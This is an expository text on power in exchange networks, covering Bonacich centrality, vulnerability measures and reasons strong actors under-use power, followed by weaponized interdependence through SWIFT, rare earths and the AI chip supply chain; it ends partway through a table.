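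Bonacich thought that centrality and bargaining power had something in common, because in both cases a person's standing depends on the standing of the people they are linked to. What differs is whether strong neighbours help or hurt. He therefore proposed a family of measures in which a single number, β (beta), sets the direction of the effect. In this family, person i's score is the sum, over all of i's partners j, of:

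α + β × (j's score)

Each partner contributes a fixed amount, α, plus or minus something that depends on how well placed that partner is. Since everybody's score depends on everybody else's, one has to solve for all of them together. In matrix form, the solution is:

c(α, β) = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

R is a table with a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where two people can trade and a 0 elsewhere. The 1 at the end of the formula is a column of ones, so R1 is the list of everyone's degrees. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and the raised −1 means a matrix inverse, the matrix counterpart of division. Changing α multiplies every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

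With α = 1, the five-person network gives these scores:

| β | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.92 | 6.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

If β is zero, the measure depends only on a position's number of partners. If β is positive, D ranks highest, as in the standard measures, and if β is negative, the Es rank highest, as in the experiment.

The scores at β = −0.4 show why a negative β penalises people whose partners are well placed. Each E scores 1.54 and so contributes 1 − 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.38, to D, which has two such partners and scores 0.77. E1 also has two partners, but F1 contributes 0.85 to it and D contributes 0.69. E1's partners are worth more to it because they have so little elsewhere, which is much the same as Emerson's account of dependence.

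### Counting routes

The formula is also the sum of a series:

c(α, β) = α(R1 + βR²1 + β²R³1 + …)

R1 gives the number of routes of length 1 from each person, R²1 gives the number of length 2, and so on. These routes may double back, so going from D to E1 and back counts as a route of length 2.

| Position | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
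| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

D and the Es have the same number of routes of every odd length, but D has more of every even length. Odd-length routes always add to the score, while even-length routes add to it if β is positive and reduce it if β is negative. In this network, D therefore ranks above the Es when β is positive and below them when β is negative, whatever the size of β.

The graph-theoretic power index of Markovsky, Willer and Patton also adds routes of odd length and subtracts those of even length, but it weights long and short routes equally and excludes routes that double back. In Bonacich's series, each extra step multiplies a route's weight by β, so the measure is local when β is near zero and reflects more of the network as β moves away from zero. The series has a finite sum only if the absolute value of β is below one divided by the largest eigenvalue of R. For the five-person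 network, this limit is about 0.58.

A positive β can be read as the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With α = 1, a person's score is then the expected number of communications that the person sets off, directly or indirectly. A critic of an earlier measure had complained that it would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president. Bonacich illustrated the effect of β with a small hierarchy in which A has one subordinate, B, who has two subordinates. A scores 1 + 2β and B scores 2, so B ranks higher only while β is below 0.5, meaning that B passes an order on to any given subordinate less than half the time.

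Although a positive β can be interpreted as a probability, a negative β is better understood as a measure of how much a partner's alternatives weaken one's own position.

### How well the measure does

The formula ranks the Es first in the networks of 5, 10 and 13 that Cook and her co-authors simulated, as long as β is negative. It is less reliable about who comes second. Cook and her co-authors had expected D and the Fs to be equally weak, but Bonacich noted that in the experiment the Es earned less from D than from the Fs, on average 13.97 points against 15.43. He regarded his measure as compatible with D's small lead over the Fs. However, D did slightly worse than the Fs in the last block of rounds with high pay. The measure's ranking of D and the Fs also depends on β. D is ahead if β lies between −0.5 and 0, they tie at −0.5, and D falls behind if β is closer to the limit.

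The experiments on lines of people provide another check, because the positions next to the ends have the same degree as those further in. The scores below use α = 1 and β = −0.4.

| People in the line | Score of those next to the ends | Points they earned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 1.48 | 16.4 |

The measure correctly ranks the lines of five and seven above the lines of four and six. However, it ranks the line of six above the line of four, although people in the line of six earned less. It also gives the lines of six and seven nearly the same score, although their earnings differed by four points. The scores are useful for ranking positions, but the formula doesn't convert them into points.

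The measure fails on the network of seven, in which D has three partners, each E has two and each F has one. D has six routes of length 2, each E has four and each F has two, twice the number of partners in each case. Each further step doubles the counts again, so the scores stay in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 for every β. D always scores highest, but in the simulations the Es earned more than D.

Bonacich dealt with this by making the links between the Es and the Fs one-way, so that each F contributes to its E's score but gets nothing in return. The Fs then score zero, and the Es overtake D when β is below about −0.33. He called the change an ad hoc solution, which is a fair description because the theory gives no reason to treat the F's link as one-way in this network and two-way in the others. Someone who did not already know the results would have had no reason to make the change.

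He also warned that the measure does not account for the value of what people offer. The only lender in town that makes roof loans and the only shop that sells picture frames could have the same score. In Emerson's terms, the measure reflects the availability of goods but not how much people want them.

### Choosing β

A researcher has to choose β before calculating Bonacich power scores. Rodan (2011) wrote *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* after reading a manuscript that had used the default value without explanation. To find out how often the choice matters, he calculated each network's scores at the most positive and the most negative β and correlated the two lists.

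In four well-known data sets, the choice of β often made little difference. The correlation was over 0.98 for a group of society women in the American South and for international trade flows, but 0.686 for the network around Cosimo de' Medici in Renaissance Florence, which had fewer links and longer chains. On artificial networks, Rodan found that β matters most when links are sparse, chains are long, and many people have only one partner. In the five-person network, the correlation is 0.25.

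He suggested calculating the scores at both extremes of β, and degree if necessary, instead of looking for the best value in between. In 99% of the networks he generated, these three sets of scores together accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores at intermediate values of β.

Bonacich objected to part of this in *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter when Using the Bonacich Power Measure* (Bonacich and Rodan). He agreed that the extreme values of β are usually the right ones to calculate, but he thought the sign must depend on the kind of relation, not the shape of the network. A negative β would be wrong in a study of high school popularity even if it gave the same ranking as a positive one, because pupils gain popularity from popular friends.

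Rodan had also described a positive β as suitable for cooperative people and a negative β for competitive ones. Bonacich's comment gives a counterexample from college sport. Teams are competitors, but a team rises in the polls by playing highly ranked opponents, so β should be positive. Rodan conceded that he had confused people's motives with how status passes between them.

Rodan's reply also raises a problem that Bonacich's rule does not solve. A researcher who believes that powerful contacts do harm might choose a negative β and find that people with high scores earn more. But in a network where both extremes of β give nearly the same scores, a researcher with the opposite belief would have chosen a positive β and also found support. Researchers can use theory to choose the sign, but the data from that network cannot confirm the theory.

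Bonacich and Rodan also disagreed about how to detect such networks. In a line of three people, moving β from one extreme to the other changes the end scores from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the middle score at 0.71. The correlation between the two sets of scores is still 1, because a correlation ignores their level. Bonacich proposed using the slope of a regression line without an intercept, which is zero in this example. In his response, Rodan tested both measures in 1,000 simulated trials and found that the correlation better predicted whether a researcher could separate the two effects in data. The slope no longer helped once he took network size into account.

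Bonacich had also suggested finding the β that best fits an independent measure of power and treating it as a fact about the network. His example was American railroads around 1900. Those that shared directors with many others were not especially powerful, because power lay in separate communities of firms and the most central railroads were on the edge of all of them. A negative β would fit that pattern, and he expected a more positive one to fit if the system later became better integrated. This is reasonable as description, but a researcher who chooses β to fit the outcome cannot claim that the measure predicted it.

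### Dividing by the neighbours' power

An alternative measure needs no β. It defines a person's power as the sum of one divided by each partner's power:

power of i = sum over partners j of 1 / (power of j)

Each partner contributes the reciprocal of its own power, so a partner with a power of 2 contributes 0.5 and a partner with a power of 0.5 contributes 2. Weak partners therefore contribute more than strong ones, as they do in Bonacich's measure with a negative β. A version of Bonacich's measure with a negative β is a first approximation to the reciprocal measure.

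The equation has no solution in the five-person line. F1's only partner is E1, so if E1's power is, say, 4, F1's must be a quarter. F1 then contributes 4 to E1, which is E1's whole score, so D must contribute nothing. But every partner with finite power contributes something. The usual remedy is to give each person a small link to themselves, which acts as a little power from outside the network. With self-links of 0.15, the five-person line gives the Es 2.87, D 0.87 and the Fs 0.60.

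The same calculation on the network of seven gives each E 2.27, D 1.43 and each F 0.67. This ranks the Es first, which Bonacich's formula does only with one-way links. The self-links are also an adjustment of arbitrary size, but here the same adjustment applies to both networks. A cruder version, which adds up one divided by each partner's number of partners, gives D 1.5 and each E 1.33 in this network, so it wrongly ranks D first, as Bonacich's formula does with two-way links.

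### Taking a person out

In 1983, Cook and her co-authors proposed a different kind of measure, called vulnerability. It measures how much less the rest of the network can earn when one person is removed. It uses the points on each link, so it can include the 8-point link that the centrality measures leave out.

The whole five-person network can earn 48 points in a round. Without E1, the others can earn at most 32, with 24 from a trade between D and E2 and 8 from one between F1 and F2, so the network loses 16 points. Without D, each E trades with its own F and the total is still 48. Without F1, E1 trades with D and E2 with F2, and the total is again 48. Vulnerability is therefore highest for the Es and no higher for D than for the Fs. In the seven-person network, removing an E lowers the total by at least 16 points, and removing anyone else does not lower it.

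David Willer disputed in 1986 that vulnerability correctly locates the positions with power. The line of four, W–X–Y–Z, illustrates one weakness of the measure. The four people can earn 48 points in total. Without W, the other three can make only one trade, and without X, only Y and Z can trade, so either removal loses 24 points. The measure therefore rates all four people equally, but the two in the middle earned 14.1 points to their partners' 9.9. Wherever everyone can find a partner, removing any one person breaks up a trade, so vulnerability misses the smaller advantages that Willer's group called weak power.

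The reply, *Point and Line vulnerability as Bases for Predicting the Distribution of Power* (Cook, Gillmore and Yamagishi, 2010, the date of an online archive copy), considers the effect of removing lines as well as points. Removing a line means supposing that two people can no longer trade with each other. In the line of four, losing the link between W and X costs the network 24 points, and losing the link between X and Y costs nothing. W's only link is one whose loss reduces the total, while X also has a link that can be lost without reducing it, so removing lines shows a difference between W and X that removing points does not. In the five-person network, no single link is needed to reach 48 points, so removing lines shows no differences, and the Es stand out only when people are removed.

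A group can also hold a strong position. Bozzo, Franceschet and Rinaldi (2013) measure a group's power by counting the people whose partners are all in the group, then subtracting the group's size. In the five-person line, D, F1 and F2 can trade only with the two Es, so the Es as a pair have a power of 3 − 2 = 1, though neither has a positive score alone. In the line of four, X and Y together score 2 − 2 = 0. A positive score means that more people depend on the group than belong to it, so under the one-trade rule at least one of them must go without a trade. But the measure counts any link as a full alternative. If the 8-point link is included, F1 and F2 no longer depend wholly on the Es, and the pair's power drops to −1.

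### Which measure to use

The choice of centrality measure should depend first on how one trade affects another. If trades help each other, as when goods or messages pass through several hands, the standard centralities are suitable, and the kind of advantage narrows the choice. Closeness fits an advantage from getting news early, eigenvector centrality or Bonacich centrality with a positive β fits reputation gained from one's partners, and betweenness fits tolls on goods in transit, provided that the goods have no easy route around the toll.

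If one trade rules out another, a measure should lower a person's score when their partners have good alternatives. In a large network, a negative β or the inverse-power measure does this and gives a ranking of positions. Calculating the scores with a positive β is also useful, because if the two sets of scores agree, the data cannot show which account is right. In a network small enough to draw, checking who can be left out and what each link is worth gives more reliable answers than any of these scores.

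If the relations do not affect each other, as with the town lender's loans, the shape of the network is a poor guide to power. Many actors, though, have relations of more than one kind. The flour wholesaler's links to different mills are negatively connected, because buying from one gives it less reason to buy from another, while its purchases from mills and its sales to bakers are positively connected. A single score with one β would treat both kinds of connection as the same. It is better to analyze the wholesaler's position among the mills separately from its position between mills and bakers.

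## Why people in strong positions take less than they could

In the three-person line, the middle person should in theory get all 24 points, and got about 23. People in most other strong positions earn far less than their theoretical maximum. The Es earned 17.5 points in the five-person line, where their share in the core is 24, and between 15 and 17 in the 1983 network, where their limit is 20.

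People in strong positions may take less than they could either because they don't ask for more or because the weaker side refuses to give it. Researchers have proposed several reasons for each, some of which apply only under conditions that the standard experiments exclude.

### Fairness

Cook and Emerson (1978), in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, compared balanced and unbalanced networks. As Neuhofer and colleagues describe the design, everyone in the balanced network had the same number of equally valuable relations. In the unbalanced network, everyone also had the same number of partners, but trades with one central person were worth more than the others. The gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's shrank to almost nothing in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one.

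The central people gained this advantage without knowing their position or how much power they had. Cook and Emerson also found that concerns about equity kept them from using all of that power. People can't object to an unequal split without knowing what the other side earns, so Cook and her co-authors restricted information in 1983. The Es still stopped well short of 20 points. Fairness therefore probably explains little of the shortfall in that study.

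Chakraborty and colleagues happened to test the effect of knowing what a partner earns. In some games of their preliminary session, each player paid a private cost of up to 40% of a deal's value for every deal closed. In a few of these games, the experimenters set everyone's cost to zero without telling the players. The payoffs were then the same as in the games without costs, but players could not be sure what their partners were earning. Players closed 93% to 97% of the possible deals in the five networks, compared with 72% to 85% when everyone knew there were no costs.

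People seem to hold out longer when they can work out exactly how much the other side would gain. But the games with costs came later in the session, so practice may explain some of the difference. The splits did not become consistently more unequal when profits were uncertain. In this experiment, knowing a partner's profit had more effect on whether people reached a deal than on its terms.

Refusing unequal terms can reduce the number of trades a group completes. In the main session, networks with more unequal splits completed a larger share of their possible trades (correlation 0.52). In the earlier session, where players had no limit on deals, the correlation was strongly negative. People accept an unequal split more easily when the alternative is no trade, and with no limit on deals nobody faced that choice.

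Fairness can do little against direct competition, as the near-total splits in the line of three show.

### Commitment to a known partner

The theories assume that people take the best offer available. Cook and Emerson found that participants instead formed commitments to particular partners, and that these commitments impeded the use of power. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men. People in the same position can therefore use power to different degrees, so it makes sense to average over many people when measuring what a position is worth.

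In the five-person network, commitment limits both what an E earns now and what it can earn later. Suppose E1 has been trading with F1 at 13 points to 11, and D, after several rounds without a trade, offers E1 18. If E1 switches, F1 goes without a trade and will offer more in the next round. If E1 stays with F1, it gives up 5 points now, and F1 has no reason to offer more later. The Es' advantage grows only because they keep switching, so it stops growing when they stay loyal.

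Some loyalty of this kind is a response to risk. Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, studied how uncertainty affects patterns of trade. According to Cheshire and Cook (2004), in *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty*, participants in his experiment traded goods in two environments. In one, they knew the goods' true value. In the other, they learned it only after negotiating, so sellers could misrepresent their goods. Participants formed more commitments in the second environment, staying with partners who had proved honest and passing up potentially more profitable trades with untried partners.

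Cheshire and Cook compare the markets for rice and rubber. Buyers can judge the quality of rice more easily than that of rubber, so rice buyers have less reason to commit to one seller.

A strong actor may stay with a reliable partner because its outside option is worth less than it looks. If there is a one-in-three chance that what D supplies will turn out to be worthless, D's offer of 18 points is worth 12 on average, and E1 does better to keep the 13 it gets from F1. E1 is not holding back, because the risk leaves it with less power than a table of offers would suggest.

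An experiment by Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998) shows that risk of this kind is not the whole explanation. Participants could stay with their current partner or enter a pool of unknown ones. In every version, leaving had a higher expected value than staying, even after allowing for bad partners, but people still gave up sizeable gains to avoid the risk. They were more likely to stay when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and also when its size was.

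Cheshire and Cook report that under high uncertainty, people with little trust in others formed commitments fastest, while more trusting people kept looking for new partners for longer. A distrustful person in a strong position may therefore use less power than a trusting one, because the threat to leave depends on being willing to deal with strangers.

The risk of poor quality cannot explain the results of the standard exchange experiments, because participants divide points under binding agreements and a point is worth the same whichever partner it comes from. That risk should matter much more outside the laboratory. Kollock later found that buyers of some high-value goods on eBay paid more to sellers with better reputations.

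### Favours without negotiation

Most of the experiments so far used negotiated exchange, in which two people agree on the terms of a binding deal. Neuhofer and colleagues contrast this with reciprocal exchange, in which one person does something for another without knowing whether, when or how much the other will give in return. Coworkers do this when they cover for each other, as do neighbours when they lend each other tools.

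Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, predicted that people would use power less in reciprocal exchange than in negotiated exchange. The reasoning, according to a summary of Molm's project on Grantome, is that both sides in a negotiation know and accept the benefits in advance, even if these are unequal. In reciprocal exchange, each person acts alone and knows much less about what will follow, so the availability of other partners should affect the two forms of exchange differently.

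Suppose one person in a street owns a van, and two neighbours have nobody else to borrow one from. If the three bargained over each loan, the owner could lend the van to whichever neighbour offered more. If they do each other favours instead, the owner can gain only by lending the van less often than the neighbours help in return. But a neighbour who goes without the van one weekend cannot tell whether the owner wants more help, needed the van or forgot, and may respond by helping less.

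The experiment supported the argument's underlying logic but only some of its specific predictions. Molm and colleagues also concluded that they needed to look more closely at time. A negotiated deal settles both sides' benefits at once, while the return for a favour may come much later, so a person who wants to exploit an advantage has to plan further ahead when exchanging favours.

In *Power, Trust, and Fairness*, a summary of the wider programme, Molm (2003) reported that reciprocal exchange led to weaker power use, more trust and affective commitment, and a stronger belief that the partner was fair. In *Risk and trust in social exchange*, Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) traced the difference in trust to risk. People can show that they are trustworthy only if they could let their partner down, and a binding agreement removes that opportunity.

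*In the eye of the beholder* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 2003) found that people judged their partner less fair when they had agreed on terms through negotiation than when the terms had simply emerged, because negotiation drew attention to the conflict between the two sides and led people to think badly of the other's motives.

These results suggest that the standard experiments overstate how much friends, neighbours and colleagues exploit an advantage. They do not explain why negotiators in those experiments settled for 17 points instead of 20 or 24. Reciprocal exchange also does not remove the effect of dependence, which Molm's experiment on value found in both reciprocal and negotiated exchange.

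### Attachment from repeated agreement

The sociologists Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon proposed that people become attached to a relation simply by reaching agreement in it many times. According to Lawler's *Relational Cohesion Theory* (2010), completing a deal makes people feel mildly good, and failing to complete one makes them feel bad. Since a deal takes two people, they attribute some of the feeling to the relation. After enough successful deals, they begin to see the relation as something that unites them and to value it for its own sake. They are then inclined to stay in it even if they could do better elsewhere.

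The process depends on people giving each other credit. If negotiators credit their own skill for a good deal, repeated success should not create attachment.

In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon tested the theory in three experiments, each on a different sign of commitment: staying with a partner despite attractive alternatives, giving token gifts, or contributing to a joint venture. According to the grant summary on Grantome, they planned to use 80 same-sex pairs in each experiment, divided among four conditions. Experiments on the theory vary how much two people depend on each other in total, which corresponds to Emerson's cohesion, and whether they depend on each other equally, which corresponds to his power advantage. Equal dependence and greater total dependence both increased commitment, but only by leading to frequent agreement, then good feeling, then a sense of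 cohesion.

Attachment is therefore least likely between people with unequal power, which is where the puzzle arises. *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* reports a further experiment, which placed pairs in larger networks. Cohesion developed through positive emotion between people with equal power but not between those with unequal power. In the five-person network, every 24-point link joins an E to someone in a weaker position, so the theory gives no reason to expect the Es to take less from D or the Fs out of affection.

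In the same experiment, central people also exploited peripheral ones less when everyone in the network shared a group identity, although the individual pairs became no more cohesive. Strong actors may therefore take less from weaker partners because they all belong to the same group, even without being attached to any of them. Students who sit alone at terminals and know nothing about each other share little group identity, but firms in one town or members of one profession may share a good deal.

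### Running out of time

Participants in position E in the 1983 experiment did not know that their position was strong, so they could not have decided to be lenient. They may not have had enough rounds to discover how much they could get.

Cook and her co-authors simulated actors who tried only to gain points, without regard to fairness or loyalty. In the five-person network, the simulated Es were getting only about 17 to 18 points by the block of rounds in which students with high pay averaged about 17. Those students were therefore within about a point of the simulated Es, but about three points below the limit of 20.

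A hypothetical example shows why the process is slow. Suppose D, F1 and F2 each start by offering 12 points and add one point after every round in which they fail to trade. One of the three fails to trade in each round, so each raises its offer once every three rounds and needs 24 rounds to reach 20. The 1983 sessions lasted 27 rounds. If they added only half a point each time, their offers would reach 16.5 by the end.

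The calculation also shows that the comparison with the simulation depends on how far the modellers chose to make the actors adjust after each round. A larger adjustment would have brought the simulated Es to 20 sooner. The simulation shows that restraint need not explain most of the shortfall, but not how quickly an unrestrained person would have reached the limit.

Earnings in the Barcelona market had not settled by the end either. Chakraborty and colleagues found that players who took longer to close deals got a larger share of them (a correlation of 0.67 across the 36 players). The experimenters randomly reassigned positions in every game, so this difference came from the players rather than their places in the network. But the correlation covers only completed deals, so it leaves out what patient players lost when time ran out before they agreed.

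Lack of time doesn't always explain why people in strong positions don't earn more. In Emanuelson's weak-power networks, the better-placed people earned about the same in late rounds as in early ones, so their modest advantage seems to have been the most the position allowed.

### The cost of pressing an advantage

Self-interest may lead even a strong actor that knows its position to take less than it could. Emerson expected a weaker party to look for new sources or join a coalition, and heavy demands give it more reason to do either.

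Suppose a household borrows from the town lender every year, and each loan is worth $1,000 to the household. If the lender charges a $900 fee, a second lender arrives after one year, and competition then holds the town lender's fee to $400, as in the earlier example. Over five years, the town lender collects $900 once and $400 four times, or $2,500. If a $600 fee is low enough to keep the rival away, the town lender collects $3,000 over the same period.

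The coalitions in the 1984 experiment and the routes people built around critical go-betweens both support parts of this reasoning. The resentment Piskorski described is a further drawback for the stronger side, and it arises even when the weaker side has no one else to deal with.

In the standard experiments, however, the network is fixed and participants cannot form coalitions, so a strong actor risks little by taking more. This kind of restraint occurs mainly in markets and politics, where the weaker side can change its alternatives. It is also the only kind considered here that a strong actor would adopt purely for profit if it knew exactly how strong it was.

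### Inferring power from behaviour

Power use is a poor measure of positional power because different positions can produce nearly the same split. In the line of four, where the middle positions have only a slight advantage, X earned 14.1 points from W. In the five-person network, an E could hold out for nearly 20, but it averaged 13.97 against D in 1983. These two figures alone would suggest that the positions were about equally strong.

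People often take less than they could, so the observed split can understate positional power. The split can also overstate positional power, because loyalty can work against the weaker side. If a household keeps paying its old local lender a $700 fee after a cheaper lender has opened, the old lender is earning more than its position now justifies.

Changing the conditions gives better evidence than looking at one split, because each explanation implies a change that should increase the strong side's share if the explanation is correct.

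| Reason for the shortfall | Change that should increase the strong side's share |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Hide each side's profits from the other |
| Commitment because of risk | Let buyers check quality before they trade |
| Exchange of favours | Have people negotiate binding deals |
| Shared group identity | Remove the common identity |
| Lack of time | Run more rounds |
| Fear of provoking the weaker side | Stop the weaker side from finding partners or forming coalitions |

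Outside a laboratory, the most useful evidence is often a change in people's alternatives. If a supplier's terms become harsher soon after its main competitor closes, the closure probably made customers more dependent on it. Steady prices are harder to interpret, because a supplier may keep them low to avoid attracting a new competitor.

None of these reasons for restraint makes the weaker side less dependent, except where risk actually lowers the value of the stronger side's alternatives. A household that has borrowed from a lenient lender for twenty years still has no other source of credit, and if the lender sells the business, the new owner can raise the fee.

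## Chokepoints in global networks and the firms that supply AI

A government can use a strong position it does not own by giving orders to whoever holds it. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative they set up to make international transfers faster and cheaper. The United States later used SWIFT to trace terrorists' money, and then joined the European Union in using it to shut Iran's banks out of the international payment system.

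*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) draws on cases like this one to develop a theory of how states use economic networks to coerce each other. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This is positional power, except that a firm usually occupies the position and a government gets the advantage.

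Older accounts of economic coercion were about a state's own trade. A state with a large market can threaten to close it, and a state whose customer has no other supplier can threaten to stop selling. Both are cases of Emerson's dependence between two countries. Farrell and Newman add that a state with authority over a hub can interfere in dealings between other countries. For example, it can block a payment from a Korean refinery to an Iranian oil company, although it neither buys nor sells the oil.

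### Why global networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman describe several pressures that produce hubs in the internet, even though engineers designed it so that traffic could go around any blocked point and many people expected it to have no centre. In the simplest model, newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Suppose three nodes form a line, and a newcomer chooses each with a probability proportional to the number of links it has. The newcomer picks the middle node half the time. If it does, the middle node has three links and is three times as likely as any other node to get the next one.

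Hubs also save money. A thousand banks would need 499,500 separate links to connect every pair directly, but only 1,000 links to a central exchange. The exchange becomes more useful to each bank as others join, so even a rival with a better service would have to persuade many banks to move at about the same time.

In the early 1970s, banks arranged foreign transfers by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Its competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of American and European banks set up SWIFT in 1973. In Emerson's terms, they created a new source. They avoided dependence on one competitor, but their cooperative became a much larger hub, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by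 2016. In 1997, the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network to more institutions, so even more came to depend on it.

Most such hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, because American and other Western firms led the relevant technologies while the networks were growing.

### Seeing what passes and cutting others off

Farrell and Newman distinguish two advantages a government can get from a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn about others from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit others' use of the hub or to penalise them for using it.

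A government can get either advantage only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and laws and agencies that can make the hub comply. The theory therefore predicts that a government with jurisdiction but weak institutions will leave its position unused.

The internet fits this prediction. About 300 undersea cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. The National Security Agency collected data from these companies and from the places where cables come ashore. But the United States largely refrained from ordering its internet companies to cut other countries off. It had few legal means to do so, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. This case can't show which reason mattered more.

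### SWIFT and Iran

In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. It kept refusing until after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully demand the data. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records for several years to find links between suspected terrorists. Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but the EU allowed the programme to continue in return for a share of the information.

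SWIFT was first used as a chokepoint in 2012. According to its report for 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on its system. In January, an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. In February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government penalise SWIFT if it continued to serve Iran's banks. In March, the EU prohibited financial messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them.

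Iran's central bank was among those cut off, and during the nuclear talks Iran's foreign minister made restoring access a top priority. The 2015 agreement included this. That is good evidence that losing access hurt Iran, but weaker evidence that it produced the agreement, because the United States and the EU were also restricting Iran's oil sales at the time.

In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened to bring back the SWIFT restrictions, against the EU's wishes. SWIFT again disconnected key Iranian institutions, and said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had argued that the United States might have found it hard to act alone in 2012, since SWIFT is based in Europe. A likely reason SWIFT acted in 2018 is that it and the banks that own it also need access to the American financial system, so Washington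 could use one hub to control another.

Many of the penalties for dealing with Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018 were secondary sanctions, which apply to foreign firms with no presence in the United States. A German bank could previously deal with both Iran and New York. Under secondary sanctions, it can lose access to New York if it deals with Iran, so two independent relations have become negatively connected. Most banks would choose New York because it is worth far more to them.

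Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a plausibility probe, which is fair. They chose networks that already had hubs, so the studies show how a government can use a hub but not how often governments succeed in doing so.

### Why a hub can be weak

In the five-person network, D did badly when each person could make only one trade per round, but did best when goods passed from hand to hand. SWIFT resembles the second case. A payment needs both the message and the transfer, so access to SWIFT is positively connected to a bank's foreign business. A large oil exporter is in a weaker position, even if it has more customers than anyone else, because each customer can buy the same oil elsewhere. Farrell and Newman cite oil as a market that is hard to weaponize because it has many suppliers and no single point of control.

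A hub with a high betweenness score is not a chokepoint if the next-best route is nearly as good, as with the town's two bridges. Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from foreign business, all of which passes through the hub. Without the hub, it could still use couriers, barter and small foreign banks, and earn $70 million. The hub can therefore threaten the bank with a loss of only $30 million a year.

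Emerson's definition of power as the resistance that A can overcome also bears on the objection that sanctions often fail. If giving in would cost the target the equivalent of $50 million a year, the threat in this example will fail, even though carrying it out would do serious damage. A government may value a weapons programme or a war far more than its banks' profits. The EU removed several large Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia continued the war. Cases like this show the limits of what a chokepoint can achieve, but they don't show that the target was unaffected.

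### Does using a hub destroy it?

A target that loses access to a hub, or fears losing it, has a reason to build a way around it. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, so Germany tried to develop wireless communication. Vladimir Putin said of American financial sanctions that "our American friends are quite simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips.

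Farrell and Newman accept much of this. They expect states to stay in a network until the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits, and they think that overuse could slowly weaken American power. But they reply that leaving is hard because a replacement is of little use until many others join it. They agree with Drezner that the greatest danger to the United States is that its allies will leave, since European states have hubs of their own or could plausibly build them. In 2018, Germany's foreign minister called for a European payment channel independent of the United States, but Farrell and Newman doubted that the EU could build the institutions for it.

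By 2025, Farrell and Newman were more concerned about other states using the same methods. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Weaponized World Economy* argued that China had learned to exploit chokepoints of its own while the United States was damaging the institutions it needs to use its position well. This extends their second condition, since a country can lose this kind of power by weakening its agencies even if the network stays the same.

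### Rare earths in 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors. Many countries have the ore, but China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced new tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences to export seven of the metals and magnets containing them. Within weeks, some American, European and Japanese carmakers paused production because they could not get magnets. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

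In October, the ministry extended the controls to five more metals and claimed authority over goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. The United States had long made similar claims about American technology. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have widened its own export restrictions.

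China met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions. It had jurisdiction over the refineries, as well as a 2020 export control law and a ministry to run the licences. But the case does not fit their account of how hubs form, because a refinery does not become more useful to each customer as others join. Emerson's theory is enough to explain the result. Carmakers needed the magnets badly and could not get them anywhere else in the few months their stocks would last. The case also shows that two countries with chokepoints can restrain each other, since both gave something up to restore supplies.

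The evidence on erosion is mixed. After China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in the Australian supplier Lynas and reduced its reliance on China, though China remained its largest supplier. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But China still did most of the world's refining that year. New sources can take more than a decade to reduce this kind of dependence, while a government can exploit it within a few weeks.

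### The AI supply chain

A large AI model depends on a series of industries, each of which needs the one before it. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Chip factories use those machines to produce accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, and AI laboratories use them to build models.

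| Layer | Leading suppliers | Governments with jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | One: ASML | The Netherlands, and the United States through American components |
| Making the most advanced chips | Three: TSMC, which has most of the business, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States |
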